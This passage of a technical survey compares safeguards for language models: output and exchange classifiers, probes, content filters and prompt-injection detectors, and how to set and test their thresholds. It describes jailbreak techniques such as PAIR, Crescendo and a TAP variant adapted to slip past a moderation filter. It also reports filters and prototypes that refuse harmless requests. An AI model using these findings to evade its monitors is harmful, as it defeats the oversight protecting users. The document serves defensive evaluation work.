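The number of independent checks that a set is equivalent to is *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share of attacks that the whole set misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent check would have added. For the patterns and the judge, *n* was 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

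A check's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of patterns for cloud services cut the pattern gate's misses by 20%, but it caught no attacks that had got past any combination of three judges.

These results come from fixed examples that nobody adapted to the gates. The developers had also tuned the patterns on one of the three collections and patched them after failures on another. On the third, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the default patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Pairing patterns with a judge still seems sensible, but the near-independence in the table doesn't predict what an attacker who knows the patterns could do.

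Judges can also return "review", which hands the case to a person. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of them if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't, so its value depends on whether somebody reads the cases it hands over. A judge's results also depend on its set-up. Two runs recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed in batch size and apparently in their instructions, flagged 6 and 76 of the 379 harmless actions.

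A low average correlation between the checks' errors can hide a group of attacks that most of them miss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of language-model judges, describes "vulnerable-subgroup failure", in which the average correlation between judges' errors falls while wrong majorities become more common. A developer should therefore examine the attacks that got past every check for any common features.

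The formula also stops applying once the attacker adapts. Someone who tailors a separate prompt for each check is no longer sending them all the same input, and in a chain of checks, one component may change the text passed to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small and weakly protected model, both individually and as a full stack. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, calculations from the individual results underestimated how often attacks got through the full stack. The calculations also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

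They looked for safeguards that fail on different requests and did not find any. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Most of the seven safeguards also had very little effect. One, a guard model, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack got past it 19% of the time.

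### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of the output checks it uses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, early 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allowed explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on this data, one for the input and one for the answer.

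After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold.

For the main test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype being tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed. One apparent success came from a bug that sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired.

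A retrained version was usable. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests on chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using prompts from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the model's own safety training, and 2% of the time with the prototype's input classifier added. Adding the output classifier reduced this to 0.5%, stopping three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

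### Reading the input and the answer together

Later tests showed that checking inputs and outputs separately missed some attacks, because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a worse answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

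Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair of input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given the answer too. They also built two systems that use less compute, and paid outsiders to attack all four. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

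| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier failed about half as often per attempt as the older pair, but it failed only twice, so the counts alone are weak evidence that it is more robust. It received 24.5% of the attempts. If both systems had the same true failure rate, each of the 15 failures would therefore have had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and it would have had two failures or fewer about one time in four.

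All three later systems read whole exchanges, and together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a split that favourable about one time in 22, which is more convincing. But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true when attackers build on their earlier ones.

The tests also differed in other ways. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference. For the tests of the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later results somewhat more impressive.

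The classifiers' developer ran all these tests, which covered weapons-related jailbreaks and provide little evidence about prompt injection. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,700 hours of testing is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

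### How the probe and the cascade work

The saving from a cascade depends on how much traffic the first check passes on. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *e* the share of traffic that the first passes on, then

cost per exchange = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With *c*₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious way to save more was to reduce the compute it used.

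The final system uses a probe for this, which reads activations from all layers of the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. That makes *c*₁ practically zero. The probe forwards 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure.

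The final system costs roughly one-fortieth as much to run as the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving comes from the cascade, because a newer second-stage classifier and other engineering improvements had already cut the cost by a factor of three. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the checks would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

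Training a probe to give a verdict at every token raises a difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same opening. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by

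*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t* and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum runs over every position *s* in the exchange. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, because in use a single alarm can end the answer. The score is also an average over 16 tokens in training, and a running average in use, so one odd token can't trigger it.

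On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks and nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Its scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits Yang's results, in which different kinds of checks complemented each other better than two judges did.

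When the probe passes on an exchange, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means harmful and harmless are equally likely. Suppose the system refuses anything above zero (an invented threshold). If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the weighted score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the system allows the answer. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the weighted score is 0.65 and the system refuses. Unlike a rule that flags when either check fires, a weighted score lets a strongly negative classifier score outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

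In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the full system recorded its verdicts without acting on them and flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would pass 55,000 on for further checking and the full system would flag 500, so few of the users behind the other 54,500 would notice anything.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for the original classifiers in 2025. Its table gives 0.073% for the pair it rebuilt for comparison, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Differences this small could reflect what users happened to ask, since the other figures come from the first week after each system's deployment. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, so nobody can calculate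 the precision.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can't easily control a model's internal state. The Vicuna experiments suggest otherwise, at least for a simple probe on a small model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but it blocked none of the optimised attacks. Their attacker could test every candidate prompt against the probe, whereas Anthropic's participants had only a customer's access.

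### A cascade at Google DeepMind

A second developer, Google, reached a similar design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings led Google to deploy such probes on Gemini. Their cascade allows requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide.

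When the language model judged about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either component alone and cost about one fiftieth as much as the language model. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for the lower cost is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

The way a probe combined its token scores greatly affected how many harmful requests it missed. Kramár and colleagues hid such requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of it harmless code. A basic probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them. Their preferred probe, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3%. It still missed 42% of requests that a language model had disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Their probes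 read only inputs, so the study doesn't test the advantage of reading the answer.

### Safety filters against known jailbreaks

Most developers will use a ready-made filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used six of these filters to check the inputs and outputs of several language models, then tested them against ten published jailbreak methods. They conclude that nearly every method can be detected by at least one filter. The same filters' results on plain requests, with no jailbreak, provide a baseline for interpreting that finding.

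| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 as judge | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flagged everything, so if it is in the set, at least one filter is bound to flag almost any attack. Llama Guard did best overall. InjecGuard's 47% isn't a fair score, because InjecGuard looks for injections and the test requests were ordinary harmful ones.

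The harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes this a demanding test. Xin and colleagues found that the filters still react to words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party" in historical questions. However, it is debatable whether some of their harmless examples are harmless, including one that asks how to access a cash machine remotely.

Using the same filter on both sides of a model helps less than multiplication suggests. Against PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts for another, Llama Guard caught 87% of the prompts sent to Mistral 7B and 76% of the answers. If the misses were independent, about 3% of attacks would have passed both filters, but 9% did. (A few entries in the study's tables contradict each other, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight.)

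The results for Crescendo, the attack that escalates over many turns, are harder to interpret. Xin and colleagues write that the final harmful output remains detectable. With GPT-4o, however, Llama Guard flagged 95% of the inputs and only 11% of the answers, although the attack had succeeded in 43% of cases. The output filter can have flagged at most about a quarter of the forbidden answers, so most of the detections came from the input filter.

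All of these methods attacked the model without taking the filter into account. In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed an automated attack called TAP so that it kept revising its prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. With the filter in place, this raised TAP's success rate against Mistral 7B from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is little extra work for an automated attack, though Xin and colleagues take the result as evidence that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak requires. A filter that has stopped many published jailbreaks may therefore do little against someone who tests against it.

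### The six test items with output checks

The entries below are predictions based on the results above. The output-only check and the exchange classifier look for forbidden content, and the action check compares each proposed tool call with the user's request.

| Item | Right result | Output-only check | Exchange classifier | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock override | Flag | Flagged if a forbidden answer follows | Flagged if a forbidden answer follows | Missed |
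| Reworded override | Flag | Flagged if a forbidden answer follows | Flagged if a forbidden answer follows | Missed |
| Researcher's question | Pass | Passed | Probably passed | Passed |
| Emailed instruction | Flag | Missed | Uncertain | Flagged |
| Password confirmation | Pass | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Slow conversation | Flag | Probably flagged at the forbidden answer | Flagged then or earlier | Missed |

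The two overrides get the same result because the output check doesn't depend on their wording. If the model ignores the override, an output check has nothing to flag, and no harm has occurred. But the developer doesn't learn that somebody tried. An input detector that only writes to a log can record the attempt without blocking anyone.

The action check misses both overrides because the user asked for the resulting action. If a user tells a shop's assistant to ignore its refund limit and pay him the full amount, the payment matches his request. The check can catch this only if it also compares the payment with the developer's rules.

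An output-only check can miss the attack in the emailed instruction, because the customer records leave through a tool call and the final answer may contain only the delivery date. An exchange classifier might detect the attack if it also processes tool outputs and calls, but Anthropic trained its version to recognise weapons content rather than leaked customer records.

An output check is more likely to let the researcher's question through than any detector that reads only the input, because an explanation of why an override works contains nothing forbidden. A strict policy might still forbid an answer that quotes working attack text at length, even for a researcher.

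## Setting the threshold and testing the detector on real traffic

Most entries in the tables for the six test items are only expectations, because a detector's errors depend on the text it screens. A developer can replace them with measurements by testing the detector on traffic from the system it will protect. The test has six steps:

1. Collect harmless items from the system, in the exact form in which the detector will receive them, and include messages that discuss attacks.
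2. Add attacks that the detector has not seen before, sorted by type.
3. Decide what share of harmless items the detector may flag (the false-positive budget).
4. Set the threshold on one sample of harmless items, then measure both error rates on other items.
5. Convert the errors into blocked tasks or conversations.
6. Repeat the test when the traffic, the detector or the protected model changes.

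Published evaluations often skip at least one of these steps, and the omission can change the result a great deal.

### Harmless traffic from the system itself

A threshold set on a public collection of harmless prompts can flag more harmless messages from real users than intended. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC*, running five detectors, four of which read a model's internal signals, with each of four open chat models. They set every threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then ran the detectors on harmless messages that people had sent to real chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the messages from ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection of real messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model flagged more than 5%.

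Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples that MTK compares prompts with, which may explain part of MTK's gap. But GradSafe has no such link to Dolly, and it exceeded the false-alarm limit on ToxicChat with all four chat models. Setting the thresholds on real messages brought false alarms back to about 5% but lowered detection. With the chat model Mistral, GradSafe's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 75% to 35%.

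Developers who use real logs have to check them for attacks, since a few attacks among the supposedly harmless items can push the threshold too high. Only the highest-scoring items affect a strict threshold, so a reviewer can read those and skip most of the rest. Messages that discuss attacks are probably rare in the logs, so it's better to collect them separately and report their false-positive rate on its own. NotInject can't replace this collection because its prompts don't quote attacks.

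A new agent has no logs yet. In place of logs, Liu used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which supply a known-correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any planted text and recorded what the tools returned, collecting 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks. These outputs are harmless by construction, so nobody has to label them. A developer can do the same by scripting routine tasks on a test account.

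To get attacked outputs, Liu planted instructions in the data, repeated the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching for the planted text, but this failed because AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it formats an output. The search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless, so a detector that flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

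### How many harmless items a claim needs

Suppose a detector flags none of *n* harmless items. If its true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, we can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below about 0.1%. With only 300 items, the limit rises to about 1%.

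A few false alarms raise the requirement quickly. The table extends the same reasoning to them.

| False alarms seen | Upper limit on the rate, from 3,000 items | Items needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 17,000 |

The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs and none of the 1,533 from τ-bench, which supports false positive rates below 0.9% and 0.2% respectively. These are good results, but if 100 in every million items were attacks, a detector with a 0.2% false positive rate would still be wrong about most of the items it flagged. Only about 5% of them would be attacks, even if it caught every attack.

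The rule assumes the items are independent. Three thousand outputs from 40 users, or the same password confirmation repeated hundreds of times, contain much less information than 3,000 unrelated items. The sample should therefore cover many users, tasks and days. The same arithmetic applies to attacks, so a detector that catches all 30 examples of one type may still miss up to about 10% of attacks of that type.

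### Setting the threshold on one sample and measuring on another

Suppose an assistant screens 20,000 tool outputs a day and its operators have time to review about 20 false alarms. They can then accept a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The developer takes 10,000 harmless outputs, sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten outputs lie above it.

Those few top outputs determine the threshold, and they would have been different in another sample. The developer therefore needs fresh items to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues set their Dolly thresholds on 200 prompts. They calculate that with so few, a threshold meant to flag 5% could flag about 9% of new prompts from the same source by chance alone.

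A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one family of jailbreaks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless messages, and all of them when it flagged 7.6%. A developer should therefore fix the budget before comparing detectors. With Llama 3, MTK had a high average area under the ROC curve, 0.96, but it caught 74% of attacks at a 5% budget and only 17% at 1%. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that some of their own detectors had learned something useful that their scores didn't reflect well enough for a strict threshold, though they didn't study this separately.

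Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the result, which Liu acknowledges favours the detectors. The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless outputs, so about six of them determined each threshold. One language-model judge caught 55% of the attacks, but the 95% interval runs from 27% to 75% because a few harmless outputs had high scores.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

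Liu compared fifteen detectors and two language-model judges on the replayed tool outputs. The third test was BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows seven of the detectors. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last three columns show the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

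| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
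| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. By that measure, PIGuard's false alarms on 29.5% of outputs would block 59.8% of harmless tasks. A developer who looked only at the rate per output would underestimate the share of blocked tasks by about half. It's better to count blocked tasks directly than to calculate them from the rate per output, because the number of outputs per task varies and false alarms may cluster in certain tasks.

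At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the attacks in the main AgentDojo test and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the attacks. But on BIPIA it caught 95.1% at the same false-positive rate, more than any other detector.

Other detectors' rankings also change from test to test, as PIGuard's does. Liu used a rank correlation to measure how closely two tests agree on the order of the detectors, where 1 means identical orders and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. When detectors were ranked by attacks caught, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, neither distinguishable from chance. When they were ranked by false alarms, the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67. A developer can therefore use published false-positive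 rates on tool outputs to eliminate some candidates, but should be much more careful with published detection rates.

The judges were small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which read the user's request together with the tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. They did worse than the best dedicated detectors, but Liu tried only one set of instructions, and larger judges might do better.

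### Overlap between training and test data

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its developers published the data, so Liu could search it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document. The matches include 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA intended for training, and 31% of the clean emails.

PIGuard's training data contains none of the attacks from BIPIA's test half, the only half used for the 95.1% score, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them. But it had trained on the same kinds of documents, with attacks from the same source planted in the same way, and the test measured little beyond how well it handled that familiar material. Someone who chose PIGuard for an agent because of this score would have been badly misled.

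Overlap doesn't always help, however. PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench's product records, but only inside short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those with a new one. Since only nine instructions were new, familiarity may still have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

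Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Horizon-Labs, trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, fits this conclusion well. A search of five of its sources found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 fit less well. Sheltron caught only a fifth of the AgentDojo attacks, although its documentation also mentions training on agent inputs. Prompt Guard 2 did much better on those attacks without any stated training of this kind. The form of the training data is probably one important factor among several.

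The searches could find only exact copies, so they may have missed paraphrases. Most of the other detectors can't be audited this way because their developers haven't published the data. The safest course is to write some test attacks, keep them private and place them in documents from the system.

### Declaring the source of an input

Sheltron accepts a source label with each text, and choosing the right one greatly reduced its false alarms at no extra cost. On AgentDojo, 28.6% of harmless outputs triggered an alarm at the default threshold when Liu labeled them "other", but only 10.6% did when Liu labeled them as tool results. On τ-bench, the same change cut the rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

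The gain from the correct label mostly disappears if the developer sets the threshold properly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the correct label raised detection from 92% to 95% on τ-bench but lowered it from 30% to 20% on AgentDojo. Similarly, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold, with almost no change in detection, but at a 1% false-positive rate PIGuard still caught only 3% of attacks. Labels and formatting are therefore most useful to a developer who has to accept the default threshold. Anyone who changes the labels or formatting later should set the threshold again.

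### Reporting each type of attack separately

An average detection rate can hide a type of attack that a detector almost always misses. In Liu's BIPIA results, the hardest type to detect was a planted instruction to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but its training data included similar ones. The next best detector caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

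Some of these may not be failures. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, left such instructions out of a related test because a detector is arguably right to give a low score to a request for a book recommendation. If prompt injection is defined by authority, the request still counts, because the stranger who planted it had no right to make it. But recommending a book does little harm, and a detector strict enough to catch every such request would probably flag a lot of ordinary email. A developer has to decide which of these cases count as attacks before calculating a detection rate.

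Biswas also tested what happens when a developer sets a threshold on one kind of text and never changes it. The thresholds for ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from a public dataset. At these thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less, so neither a slightly lower threshold nor a cascade that sends only prompts with borderline scores to a better detector would have caught many of them.

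Adding missed attacks to a detector's data can make it miss others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples resembling a family of jailbreaks it had missed. With Llama 3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family as well as the others, whose average fell from 47% to 10%. After any such update, the developer should set the threshold again and rerun the tests for every type of attack.

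Detection rates on a fixed set of attacks are upper bounds on how well the detector would do against an adaptive attacker.

### Rewording the same harmless prompt

A detector should classify two harmless messages the same way if they mean the same thing. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, turns this idea into a statistical test. Punjabi ran paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard through five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

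The 150 prompts were harmless but resembled harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be much lower. Still, the range is surprisingly wide for products that developers might treat as interchangeable.

The statistical test assumes that a prompt and its paraphrases really are interchangeable. In the usual form of such a test, the detector scores a prompt and *m* paraphrases of it, and the prompt's *p*-value is

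*p* = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high) / (*m* + 1)

With 19 paraphrases, for example, an interchangeable prompt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. A rule that flags a prompt only when *p* is 0.05 or less therefore flags at most 5% of harmless prompts, however bad the classifier is.

The assumption that prompts and their paraphrases are interchangeable is doubtful in practice. A language model asked to paraphrase a question may make it longer or more polite, or may replace the word that triggered the detector, such as "kill" in a question about a computer process. Punjabi found that the *p*-values were far from evenly spread for all five classifiers and treats this as a fault in the classifiers. But if the assumption had held, the *p*-values would have been roughly evenly spread for any classifier, apart from ties. Assuming the audit used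 the usual form of the test, the uneven values suggest that the assumption failed.

Punjabi also used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This cut false alarms to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the other four classifiers. Those four flagged harmful requests about as rarely as harmless prompts. A likely reason is that paraphrases of a harmful request are also harmful, so the original doesn't stand out among them.

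Paraphrases therefore seem more useful for finding false alarms than for setting thresholds. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the share of model answers for which at least one paraphrase changes a guard model's verdict. It includes two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases that people wrote and checked by hand, one for declining a request and one for agreeing to it. A developer could write and check paraphrases of the researcher's question in the same way. If someone has confirmed that every version is harmless, each flagged version is a false alarm, whether or not the versions are interchangeable.

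### When the traffic changes

A threshold that suits today's traffic may not suit next month's. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier gives no warning when its accuracy falls, because labels for live traffic usually arrive late or never. Leong therefore monitors the scores themselves, which need no labels. The monitor compares the most recent scores with a stored reference sample by computing

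*D* = max |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*, and the maximum runs over all values of *x*. If 2% of the reference scores were above 0.5 and 12% of recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.10. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a level chosen from tests on unchanged traffic.

In Leong's experiments with windows of 100 scores, the monitor detected 87% of changes, after about 40 items on average. These results are probably optimistic, because the text changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The monitor's false alarms also rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

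Such a monitor detects changes in harmless traffic much better than changes in attacks. If 100 items in a million are attacks, only about one in 100 windows of 100 scores contains an attack, so even a completely new style of attack would barely affect *D*. Developers have to learn about new attacks in other ways, such as from incident reports and reviews of what the output checks caught.

The developer also can't tell from an alarm whether the detector has become better or worse. Finding out requires measuring it again on a new sample of harmless items. Some changes, such as a new tool, a new language or an update to the detector, justify a new test even without an alarm. It helps to keep the old test items and run them alongside the new ones. If the results on the old items have changed, the detector or its settings must have changed. If only the new items give different results, the cause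 is probably a change in the traffic.
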